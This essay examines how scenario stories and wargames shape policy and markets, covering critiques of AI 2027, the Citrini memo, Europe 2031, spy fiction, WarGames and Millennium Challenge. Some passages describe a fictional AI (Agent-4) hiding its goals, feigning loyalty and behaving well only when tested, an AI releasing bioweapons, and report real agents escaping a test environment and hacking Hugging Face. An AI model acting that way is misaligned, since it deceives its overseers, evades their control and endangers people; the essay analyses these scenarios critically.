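*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) criticises the plot rather than the timelines. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expects slower progress than the story depicts, but he accepts its pace for the sake of argument and asks why only the leading AI benefits from it. A chart in the story shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet in 2030 its people seem to have no better protection against disease than we have today.

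In the race ending, the AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread quietly, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin lists defences that people are already developing. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that warn infected people immediately by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. The combined factor is 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses would also make a silent attack harder.

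The defences would not have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack with a high chance of partly failing. But Buterin recognises that his argument holds only if local authorities run their own security without depending on the hostile AI. That AI must also be unable to hack every defence at once or persuade people that they need none.

The race ending violates the condition about local security, because by 2030 nearly every institution depends on the same AI. Lifland told AXRP that an AI in that position would have many ways to win, and that the bioweapon was just the one the authors chose. He also put the chance of such an AI killing everyone at below 50 per cent. The bioweapon is therefore not a critical assumption, since people in the story would still lose control of their future without it.

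Buterin's objection is more damaging to an earlier part of the plot. In July 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors release AIs that nearly match what OpenBrain had in January. Governments could use these systems to look for security flaws or to check OpenBrain's advice. The plot depends on OpenBrain improving too fast for this to be enough. By September, it is making a year of progress on algorithms every week, so a system six months behind is hopelessly out of date. If progress were much slower, weaker systems would remain useful and Buterin's defenders would have time to build what he describes.

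That dispute affects policy too, because if the leading AI will quickly overpower everyone else, the main task is making that one AI safe. Buterin thinks governments should also try to prevent any AI from getting so far ahead, partly by spreading defensive technology widely. He and the AI 2027 authors agree that slowing the development of superintelligence would be good.

### Could a story about a race discourage a pause?

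AI 2027 presents the slowdown as the better choice, but some of the plot supports racing. Chinese spies steal an American model, and DeepCent is only two months behind when OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 may be working against it. OpenBrain's leaders fear that if they pause alone, China will take the lead. Even the slowdown works only because the United States has a few months to spare. A reader could conclude that the country should extend its lead now so that it has time to be careful later.

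Buterin worries about a similar conclusion, that the only safe path is to build one well-behaved AI and make sure it wins. He thinks this could make people less safe by removing their means of resisting that AI if it went wrong.

AI 2027 also gives readers reasons to favour a treaty. China approaches American diplomats about arms control in August 2027, but they do not take up the offer. In the race ending, winning the race kills Americans along with everyone else. But the authors could not write the treaty into a hopeful ending in 2025. Lifland said they spent some time on an ending with a pause longer than two or three months and could not make the politics realistic. Their failure is some evidence that a long pause would be hard to arrange. The group later wrote such a pause into AI 2040 by having governments act as it hoped they would.

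US Vice President J.D. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well.

This shows that the story reached the White House within about seven weeks, which few technical reports do, but not that it changed Vance's mind. He may have held the same view beforehand, since concern about China was already common in Washington. His answer also resembles the reasoning of the characters who choose to race, so he could have read the story closely without drawing the intended lesson.

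The AI 2027 team counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks. Lifland said the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and mostly positive, even from people who disagreed with the story. He thought many readers had rightly come to see that advanced AI might arrive soon. Like Kokotajlo, he was disappointed by the scenarios that others wrote in response.

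### How accurate was the first year?

AI 2027 included numerical predictions that anyone could check. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI agents would score 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which an earlier agent had scored 38 per cent. They expected AI companies' revenues to triple over 2025 and annual spending on data centres to double to $400 billion.

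When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to "more like 75%". The story was therefore too fast but right about the direction, even though its early events were unusual enough that many people would have doubted them.

If real progress continues at the same fraction of the story's pace, starting from April 2025, those figures give rough new dates for the story's later events.

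| Milestone | Date in the story | At 75 per cent of the pace | At 65 per cent of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | late 2027 | early 2028 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | late 2028 | spring 2029 |

These dates are earlier than the authors' own medians, partly because the calculation assumes that the story's intelligence explosion will happen. Treating the table as a new forecast would be wrong.

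The authors graded themselves, so they had some freedom to decide which predictions counted and how to combine them, though less than most forecasters because they had published exact numbers. Readers cannot tell from a percentage of the scenario's pace whether the story was more accurate than a simpler method. To find out, someone would need to compare its errors with those of a plain extrapolation made in April 2025.

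The authors' median forecasts moved in both directions, as Lifland described in the AXRP interview, recorded in the first half of 2026.

| Forecaster and milestone | Median in April 2025 | Median in their latest full update before the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, AGI | about 2031 | 2035 |
| Lifland, automation of coding | 2030 | 2032 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the team changed its definitions and the newer coding milestone is easier to reach. Lifland said he might soon move his dates earlier again because of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the rapid growth in revenue from Anthropic's coding product. Kokotajlo still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20 per cent. Both men's most likely year had changed less than their medians and was now 2028 or 2029.

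Revising a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but it makes the original harder to judge. If AGI arrives in 2029, admirers can say the story was only two years early, while critics can say the title named the wrong year. The fairest test would use the full range of probabilities the authors gave in April 2025. It would also have to allow for the story's own influence, since the story would become less accurate if it led a government to slow AI down.

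### Does a partly accurate plot confirm the theory behind it?

AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. For those years it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the plot depends on three causal claims: that AI doing AI research will produce an explosion in ability, that training will give AI systems goals their makers did not intend, and that competition will push people to continue despite the warning signs.

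Progress in 2025 is weak evidence for any of these claims, because people who reject all of them could also have expected AI to improve quickly that year. For example, a reader might give an intelligence explosion by 2030 a 20 per cent chance, and think that progress like that of 2025 had a 60 per cent chance if an explosion is coming and 50 per cent if it is not. The likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise her estimate to only about 23 per cent.

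Kokotajlo's earlier scenario has the same limitation. He published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021. *AI 2027* acknowledges that it got many things wrong but calls it surprisingly successful overall, and lists four things it predicted more than a year before ChatGPT appeared:

- models that reason step by step in writing
- better results from using more computing power for each answer
- sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips
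- training runs costing $100 million

The list is impressive, especially because it includes a policy as well as technical trends, and it is a good reason to take Kokotajlo's expectations for the next few years more seriously than those of someone with no record. But a list of successes chosen by the forecaster and his colleagues does not show how many other predictions failed, so the numerical grading of 2025 is more informative. The 2021 scenario also ended in 2026, before AI took over AI research, so its successes are weak evidence about what a superintelligent machine would do.

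Events can also resemble the plot without supporting its explanation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. This is evidence that companies struggle to control their systems, but the agents behaved quite differently from Agent-4, the AI that works against its makers in the story. Agent-4 hides its aims and doesn't try to escape, because it expects to gain more by appearing loyal until the company lets it design its successor.

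Some of the causal claims will be easier to test than others. In the story, AI assistance makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, 3 times as fast in January 2027 and 10 times as fast by June. If AI wrote nearly all the code at a real company and its research still advanced at roughly the old rate, that would count heavily against the predicted intelligence explosion, even if every test score matched the forecast. Agent-4's hidden goals would be much harder to check, because in the story it recognises when researchers are testing it and behaves well during the tests.

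## What have scenario stories done to policy and markets?

J.D. Vance read AI 2027, but nobody can say what he would have thought without it. The same problem arises whenever people credit a story with changing a policy or a share price. We can usually find out whether officials or investors read a story and what they did next, but what they would have done anyway is much harder to know, especially since alarming stories tend to sell best when people are already alarmed.

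A story's influence is also weak evidence that its threat is real. More than a century ago, a British novelist helped persuade his government to act against a network of spies that hardly existed.

### Spy novels and the Secret Service Bureau

William Le Queux was a journalist and thriller writer who specialised in invasion stories. *The Great War in England in 1897*, published in 1894, described an invasion by France and Russia. *The Invasion of 1910*, which the Daily Mail serialised in 1906, described one by Germany. Lord Roberts, a field marshal who was campaigning for compulsory military training, helped plan the fictional attack. The Mail's owner routed the German army through towns where he hoped to sell more newspapers.

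Le Queux then wrote about German spies in *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909), which mixed fiction with a claim, presented as fact, that more than 5,000 German agents were at work in Britain. Readers wrote to him about suspicious foreigners, and he passed reports to his friend James Edmonds, who ran the War Office's tiny counter-espionage section.

In 1909 Edmonds presented his evidence to a government committee. He said reported cases of German spying had risen from 5 in 1907 to 47 in 1908. In one case, a motorist near Portsmouth almost ran over a cyclist who was studying a map and swore in German. Some members were sceptical, but the committee concluded that Germany had an extensive spy system in Britain. The government founded the Secret Service Bureau that October, and its two halves later became MI5 and MI6.

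*The Defence of the Realm* (2009), Christopher Andrew's authorised history of MI5, describes a much smaller threat. The German navy had a few agents in Britain, mostly of poor quality, and the German army had no network there. Reports of spies probably rose because the public was looking harder for them, encouraged by Le Queux's stories.

The evidence that fiction contributed to the bureau's creation is unusually good, because Le Queux passed reports to Edmonds, who passed them to the committee. But Britain was also in a naval arms race with Germany and had few sources of information there, which was reason enough to set up the foreign half of the bureau. Le Queux's influence was probably greatest on the domestic half. Although the argument for it was bad, that half caught real spies in the First World War.

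### WarGames and the president's question

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the day after its release. According to Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan interrupted a White House meeting a few days later to describe the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

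In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, a leading role in protecting those computers.

The film clearly prompted the question, but the government might well have issued a similar directive later without it, because experts had raised the problem long before. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 that computers with remote users could not keep secrets safe, and the film's writers later consulted him. The Pentagon had already opened a computer security centre in 1981.

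A teenager could not have started a war from his bedroom, but the weakness in military computers was real. Reagan learned this because Vessey's staff examined the computers, and they could have reported that the computers were secure. In 1909, by contrast, much of the committee's evidence came from people who had been reading about spies.

The threat was real, but giving an intelligence agency authority over civilian computers was a poor remedy. Many members of Congress objected, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that gave most of that authority to a civilian standards agency.

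### The Day After and its hundred million viewers

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* on ABC on 20 November 1983. The film follows ordinary people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a Soviet nuclear attack. Reagan had seen it on 10 October and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed."

Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film upset him but weak evidence that it changed his policy. In the same entry, he concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. He already believed both. In the autumn of 1983 he also received a briefing on American plans for nuclear war, and he later learned that a NATO exercise that November had frightened Soviet leaders. Admirers of the film often link it to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up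 their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. That treaty came four years after the diary entry, and after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow.

William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans shortly before and after the broadcast and found little change in opinions on defence and arms control. *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, 1985) also found only limited effects on viewers' policy views. This fits the experiments on climate letters and job losses, in which stories affected feelings more than support for policies.

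The surveys may have missed part of the effect, because people had already learned what was in the film from weeks of publicity before the first survey. They also didn't measure the film's effect on Reagan, and a story that hardly moves the average viewer could still matter if it moves a president. Nobody doubted that the weapons existed, so viewers who already feared nuclear war had little to learn about whether the threat was real.

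### The Citrini memo

On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small investment research firm called Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as if it were a memo from June 2028. In the story, companies replace white-collar workers with AI agents, the workers spend less, and companies whose sales are falling cut costs by buying more AI. By the date of the memo, the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38 per cent and unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent (Fortune, 2026). Borrowers also default on private loans, and the losses reach insurance companies, as the newsletter writer Linas recounts in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

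In the preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, Citrini calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and says it aims to prepare readers for "left tail risks" (unlikely but very bad outcomes). Citrini was therefore claiming that the crisis was worth preparing for, which can be true even if it is unlikely.

Share prices fell the next day. The figures come from Mint and Linas.

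| Shares | Fall on Monday 23 February |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1% |
| A fund that tracks software companies | 4.8% |
| KKR, an investment firm | 9% |
| IBM | nearly 13% |

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction."

### Did the memo cause the fall?

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman was cautious about the cause, pointing out that investors had plenty of other reasons to be nervous. The Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, and Trump had responded with steep new ones. The European Union had suspended work on its trade deal with the United States, and many people feared an American attack on Iran.

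The pattern of losses suggests that AI was part of the explanation. Software companies sell few goods across borders, so new tariffs should not hurt them much more than they hurt other companies, yet the software fund fell almost five times as far as the S&P 500. IBM fell so much further than either that it probably also had problems specific to the company.

But investors had been selling software shares for months. The fund was already about 32 per cent below its September peak before the memo could have had any effect, and Monday's loss left it about 35 per cent below. At most, the memo contributed to the last few points of the decline. To measure its effect properly, someone could compare the share prices of companies Citrini named, such as the food-delivery firm DoorDash, with those of similar companies it did not name.

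Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which he says sent thousands of Americans into a panic. Some media historians think newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, so the example is better as a warning about how easily people come to believe in a story's effects.

Even if the memo caused the whole 1 per cent fall in the S&P 500, investors need not have believed its scenario. If they had raised their estimate of the chance of a 38 per cent crash by 2.6 percentage points, the expected value of the index would have fallen by 0.026 × 38, or about 1 per cent. They may not have had reason to raise it even that much, since Krugman notes that the memo contained no new facts. It could have informed investors who had never thought about how lost jobs might lead to unpaid loans, but many professionals had been worrying about AI and jobs for months.

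### Would lost jobs lead to a spending spiral?

Krugman accepts that AI could quickly ruin whole industries, as streaming ruined video rental shops, but he rejects the idea that spending would then collapse. He argues that if AI makes companies more productive, prices fall, and everyone who still has a job can afford more. Their extra spending makes up for what the displaced workers no longer spend.

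An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose AI saves companies $100 billion a year in wages, and workers used to spend 90 cents of each dollar they earned. If shareholders keep all the savings and spend only 40 cents of each dollar, total spending falls by $50 billion. If competition forces companies to pass all the savings on to customers, who also spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, total spending doesn't fall. The money shareholders don't spend may also pay for new investment, such as data centres.

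Citrini's main example fits Krugman's side better. In the memo, cheap AI-written apps compete with DoorDash, profits almost vanish, and drivers receive 90 to 95 per cent of the delivery fee. In that case most of the gain goes to drivers, who are likely to spend it.

Krugman allows one exception. If the people and companies who lose from AI are deep in debt, they may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence of such debts. Citrini's story depends on them, so it includes mortgages and private loans. Its critical assumption is therefore about who owes money to whom, which an investor can check today without predicting how capable AI will be in 2028.

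Fortune reported that Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, also disputed the memo, using current economic data. Such data can show that the spiral has not started, but not that it won't start later. Linas argues that the memo's scenario would require the economy to change 10 to 12 times faster than it ever has while every force that normally limits a downturn failed at once.

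Citrini and Alap Shah, who co-wrote the report, had financial interests in how people think about AI. Citrini sells research to investors, so a report read by millions is good publicity. Shah, who came up with the report's question, is a managing partner of Lotus Technology Management and chief executive of an AI company, Littlebird. After the sell-off, he told Bloomberg that he expected more swings in software shares and that chip makers would be big winners. Mint lists his jobs but not what his firm owned or had bet against. Readers would need that information to know whether he stood to gain from the sell-off, though it would not show that his argument was wrong.

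Nobody can yet check a story set in 2028 against events. But outside the story, Shah forecast that AI would probably cut white-collar jobs by 5 per cent over the following 18 months, a period that ends in August 2027.

### What happens in Europe 2031

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) came out on 11 June 2026. A group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors developed the scenario, using the format of AI 2027, and the science writer Tom Chivers turned it into prose. The heroine of his condensed version, *Europe2031* (Chivers, 2026), is Caroline Dubois, a 28-year-old European Commission official who has visited Silicon Valley and cannot get her colleagues to take AI seriously.

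In the scenario in Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), Germany and France propose in 2027 that critical public services use only European AI. Criminals then get hold of a powerful model that anyone can download, and the organisations that have already switched to weaker European systems cannot defend themselves. The United States and China respond by banning such open models. In 2029, Washington starts to ration AI by country and halves the computing power that most of Europe gets from American cloud companies.

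In one scenario, Europe's economy falls behind. An American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories, while rising French debt puts the euro under pressure. In 2031 the White House demands control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the whole AI industry depends on. Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or decline alone.

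The five proposed remedies include labour reform, support for robotics and a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan. The most expensive is a huge programme to build data centres, partly with American companies in exchange for guaranteed access to the best AI.

### What would 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power require?

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* sets this programme the target of raising the share of the world's AI computing power hosted in Europe to 15 per cent by 2031, about three times the present share. The forecast measures computing power by the gigawatts (GW) of electricity it needs, and projects a world total of 373 GW.

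| | Europe's AI computing power | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 2.3 GW | about 5% |
| 2031, on the present course | about 17.5 GW | just under 5% |
| 2031, under the authors' plan | about 56 GW | 15% |

In a July 2026 essay, Frederike Kaltheuner, who works on technology policy, put the target behind this modest-sounding percentage at 55 GW, compared with about 2 GW today. Data centres drawing 55 GW continuously would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than all of Germany used in 2024.

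Her arithmetic is right, but the comparison with today overstates what the plan adds. In the plan's own forecast, Europe reaches about 17.5 GW anyway if companies build most of what they have announced. The plan would add about 38 GW, or roughly 340 terawatt-hours a year, which is still an enormous amount for a continent that is short of grid connections and behind on its climate targets. Both figures depend on the forecast of 373 GW, which extends a projection by the AI Futures Project. If the world builds half as much, a 15 per cent share will require half the electricity.

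### A story that arrived at the right moment

Days after the story was published, the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its advanced models, as Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) reported on 15 June in *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*. The story's authors had expected Washington to ration AI in 2029. Members of the European Parliament read the story, and it informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats, according to the Guardian, as cited in Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*.

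Kaltheuner attended many private meetings on the subject in the following weeks. She reports that the discussion moved from how Europe could become independent to how it could get access to the best American models, whatever it took. She opposes the story, so her claim that it worked is more credible than the same claim from the people who wrote it. But the order to Anthropic could have made access the main topic on its own, and she could not observe what people would have said if they had seen only the order.

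Frustration with Brussels was also already widespread. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the scenario, told The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* that it "plays into an existing sentiment". The Commission had proposed tripling Europe's data-centre capacity a week before the scenario appeared, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The scenario probably gave people a shared way to talk about events that were already pushing them in the same direction. There is no sign yet that it has led to a law or budget.

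The order to Anthropic supports one of the story's critical assumptions, that the American government is willing to cut off access. It provides much less evidence about whether losing access would ruin Europe's economy. It also raises a problem for the remedy, because a data centre in France cannot run an American model if the American government forbids the company to provide it.

The scenario's argument is that a country will hesitate to cut off a continent that hosts much of the world's computing power. Its example is a continent with half of that power, but under its plan Europe would have 15 per cent and the United States about 60, so Washington might hesitate very little. Kaltheuner points out that the story itself undermines the idea of a guarantee, because the United States rations Europe as a matter of routine when chips run short in 2029.

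### The cost of acting on the wrong story

Kaltheuner's main objection to *Europe 2031* is that it covers only one of two mistakes Europe could make. It shows in vivid detail what happens if Europe ignores a real danger. In her view, it leaves out the possibility that Europe spends billions, weakens labour protections and becomes more dependent on three American cloud companies because of a danger that never arrives.

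This is slightly unfair, since the story does show a policy going badly wrong. But that policy is the Franco-German rule on European AI, which the authors oppose, and the story never shows their own plan failing.

It could fail in several ways. Kaltheuner cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that other models now trail the best ones by an average of three to four months, down from one to two years in 2023–24. If that continues, Europe could use slightly older models that are cheap or free, and would have little reason to pay for guaranteed access. In the story, the United States and China remove this option by banning open models. Kaltheuner doubts China would do this, because its companies win users abroad by giving models away.

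Other critics have imagined different endings. In *What Europe 2031 Gets Wrong*, von Thun wrote a short counter-story in which Europe mistakes dependence for pragmatism, and argued that the original story's advice would make the future its authors fear more likely. Sarah Weiler, a doctoral researcher in foreign policy, suggested an ending in which Europe lowers its environmental and labour standards to attract data centres and gains little power over the United States. In her response, also titled *Europe 2031* (Weiler, 2026), she complained that a captivating story hides the value judgements behind its conclusion. These counter-stories differ from the original on premises such as how much power data centres would give Europe.

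Weiler also worried that more data centres would speed up the development of dangerous AI. The forecast has a reasonable answer to this. Chip factories are already working at full capacity, so it assumes that building data centres in Europe would change where the chips go but not how many there are.

### What the authors say in reply

Europe 2031 (2026) anticipated some of this criticism. Its website says that the story is not a prediction and that exact dates are not the point. The story was meant to be plausible enough for people to take it very seriously, and the project chose fiction so that readers would feel the impact of AI. The website also says that the project does not mean to hide "behind a cover of fiction", and it invites corrections. The project followed through on this by publishing its compute forecast, which let Kaltheuner check what 15 per cent would mean.

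They also say that they deliberately limited the story to European sovereignty. They think there is a serious chance that advanced AI goes catastrophically wrong, and that Europe can do something about it only if it has power of its own. They took no money from the AI industry and say they have no profit motive, though some have invested in European AI companies.

Juijn told Science|Business that he would ideally want European companies to own the data centres and run them on sustainable power, but he thinks this is no longer realistic. He sees American companies as an intermediate solution while Europe builds its own cloud industry. His position directly addresses Kaltheuner's charge that the plan deepens dependence, but it relies on a judgement about what Europe can still build, which she disputes.

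A commenter who defended *Europe 2031* against Weiler compared it to a fire alarm, which nobody expects to be as thorough as a fire-safety report. Weiler largely agreed that stories are good at getting people to act, but said that acting in an ill-considered direction is worse than not acting. *Europe 2031* came with five recommendations and a target for computing power, and those need the scrutiny a safety report would get. The alarm comparison would suit a story that only warned Europe about its dependence.

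## How does a wargame produce knowledge, and how does it mislead?

If *Europe 2031* had been a wargame, the players representing Washington or Europe might have refused to do what the plot required. A wargame is therefore more likely than a story to surprise the people who created it. But its designers still decide a great deal before play begins, and they or their umpires usually also decide what each move achieves.

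### From the question to the debrief

Suppose a food ministry wants to know whether it could still buy grain if a drought led other countries to ban exports. Designing even a small game about this involves many choices, and each one builds in an assumption about the world.

| Stage | What happens in the grain game | A belief the designers build in |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The ministry asks whether it could still buy grain | The danger is a lack of grain, rather than a lack of money to pay for it |
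| Scenario | The designers announce that one exporter has lost a third of its harvest | Other exporters have a normal year |
| Roles | Players represent five governments | Private grain traders matter little |
| Moves | Each government acts once a month and may buy, negotiate or ban exports | Nothing important happens faster than that |
| Adjudication | An umpire looks up the new grain price in a table | The price doubles once two countries ban exports |
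| Debrief | Players explain their decisions and say what they lacked | Players know why they acted as they did |

If the game ends with grain at twice its old price, that price came from the umpire's table, and the ministry should check the table before it believes the result. The players' behaviour is a different kind of evidence. If three governments ban exports while they still have plenty of grain, because each expects the others to do so, the ministry has learned about a danger that nobody wrote into the rules.

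Sandia National Laboratories (2018), an American weapons laboratory that has worked on online wargames, describes a range from seminar games with almost no adjudication to games with rigid rules. A free umpire, who relies on judgement, can deal with a move that nobody expected, but his opinions then determine whether it works. Rigid rules are easier for outsiders to inspect and repeat, but they may not cover an unexpected move.

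In the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND each built a game about the Cold War, and the results showed how much design can matter. Players in the mathematicians' game were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while players in the social scientists' game held back. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) attributes the difference mainly to the realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions. The two games probably differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Still, someone who saw only one game could have formed a confident view of how leaders behave in a nuclear crisis, and that view would have depended on which game they saw.

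### Why Schelling wanted a real opponent

The best-known argument for playing wargames comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in a 1987 essay that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2020).

An analyst who plans for both sides gives the enemy only the moves he has thought of himself. He can prepare for all of them and still be exposed to moves he missed. Trying harder may add a few more, but he is still relying on his own memory and habits of thought. Another person has different ones, and so may think of moves he would not. An opponent who wants to win also has a reason to look for the plan's weak point, while a colleague reading a draft may not.

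Schelling's argument depends on the opponent having different blind spots from the player, and she may not if they trained at the same staff college. The organisers must also let her use her idea, and the umpire must let it succeed if it would succeed in reality. The argument is about finding possible moves, and a clever player may think of one that no real government would ever attempt, so a move's appearance in a game is weak evidence of how likely it is.

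That limit applies to games generally. They can uncover an option nobody had considered, a misunderstanding between officials, or a plan that everyone assumed someone else had written. People can check such findings without the game. If two ministers each believe that the other has the power to close the ports, a lawyer can look up who does. Estimating the probability of an outcome from a game is much harder, because it depends on how often real leaders would face the same situation and act as the players did. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford that is building an open archive of wargames, tells policymakers that games don't predict what will happen but can show how and why an outcome came about. That explanation is for an outcome in the game, and it applies to the real world only if the rules were realistic.

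### The fleet that sank in ten minutes

In the summer of 2002 the American military ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that Congress had ordered and that involved about 13,500 people. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a way of fighting that the command hoped to use within the decade. Pentagon officials expected superior information and new technology to make quick victories possible.

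*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which is based on interviews with most of the senior officials involved, describes a wargame set in an imagined 2007. A Blue team of 350 people played the United States. A Red team of 90, led by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, played an unnamed country that most people took to be Iraq or Iran. Blue sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that the Americans were about to attack, and struck first. Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. In about ten minutes Blue lost 19 ships, including its aircraft carrier.

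This was the kind of surprise Schelling had in mind, and Blue had received some warning of it. Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) reports that Blue's own intelligence summary had noted Red aircraft training to hit a valuable target at the same moment as surface-launched missiles. The day before Blue's deadline, about two-thirds of the aircraft Van Riper planned to use flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue did not react.

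The game also exposed a mistaken assumption by the officials who scripted Blue's intelligence. They assumed that once Blue had destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which the Americans could intercept. Van Riper instead sent his most sensitive messages by courier, and his control towers signalled to pilots with flashing lights.

General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, ordered the game's controllers to refloat the ships because real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise a landing and were available for only 36 hours. His decision was defensible, since a commander can learn a lot from starting again after a surprise, provided that someone records the first result. Blue's commander, B. B. Bell, called the attack a disaster that had taught everyone a great lesson, and his team fought off Red's later attacks.

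What the controllers did afterwards is harder to defend. According to Zenko and Van Riper, they:

- forbade Red to fire on the aircraft carrying the landing force, and told it to put its air defences where Blue could easily destroy them
- refused to let Red use chemical weapons, although the profile written for Red's commander said he would
- scripted a surrender on two of four disputed islands, because Blue could not muster enough force to take all four
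- told Blue where to find Red's commander, whom it had failed to locate, so that it could kill him on a date they had chosen in advance

Van Riper gave up command of Red after six days, but officials told the press that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts. The command's final report, which the public did not see for about ten years, admitted that the controllers had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted." Because Blue could not lose, its victory is no evidence that its concepts work. Anderson, who had been on the Red team, and Dilegge write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that teachers of wargaming use the exercise as an example of how not to run one.

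### How much did Red's victory prove?

Van Riper wasn't neutral either. He already distrusted the concepts, and according to Zenko he set out to win to expose their faults. A year earlier, in a game called Unified Vision, the controllers had told him that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the game supported its ideas.

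His report on Millennium Challenge, which the Pentagon declassified in 2024 (National Security Archive, 2024), is still valuable because it includes a check on his own success. An error in the simulation stopped one type of Blue missile from shooting down air-launched missiles. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare removed every hit by an air-launched missile from the results and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer.

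The controllers' official count was four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, they reached that count by working backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to continue. The rules also favoured Blue in less obvious ways, letting it fire 67 more anti-missile interceptors than the Navy could have had by 2007, even if deliveries had come a year early.

One of the rules may have helped Red, though. The controllers said that Blue could not revise its orders before play began, so they moved Blue's fleet into the Gulf without letting Red attack it on the way. Van Riper complained that this prevented several attacks he had planned, but it also put the carrier within his reach at the start. A real admiral might have kept it further away. Red's attack showed that a fleet in that position could be overwhelmed by cheap weapons arriving together, a possibility that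 naval officers could then study with better models. Nobody played it a second time under the same rules, so the game could not establish how often such an attack would succeed.

### Playing the invasion of Taiwan 24 times

Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) tried to avoid both problems in *The First Battle of the Next War*. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, they designed a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, played it 24 times with different assumptions, and published the rules.

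Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* describes the last day of a week of play in August 2022. Retired officers, think-tank experts and government officials stood around conference tables. One map showed the American view of the Pacific, a second showed the Chinese view, and a third, in another room, showed the fighting on Taiwan. The United States fought in every planned version except "Taiwan alone".

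CSIS's project summary, *The First Battle of the Next War*, reports that the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in most versions of the wargame, but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops. Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) reports that the results ranged from a quick Chinese defeat to a Chinese victory.

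After one wargame, nobody can tell whether heavy losses came from a single bad decision. If they recur in further games with different players and assumptions, they probably have a deeper cause. Changing one assumption at a time also helps to identify which assumptions are critical. CSIS concluded that if Washington decided to defend Taiwan, it would have to fight quickly and directly. The South China Morning Post reported that there would be no "Ukraine model", in which America sent weapons but no troops.

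The share of games that China lost depends partly on how many times the designers chose to play each version, so it doesn't measure the probability that China would lose a war. If they had played "Taiwan alone" ten times, China would probably have won a larger share of the games, even though the real military balance would have been the same.

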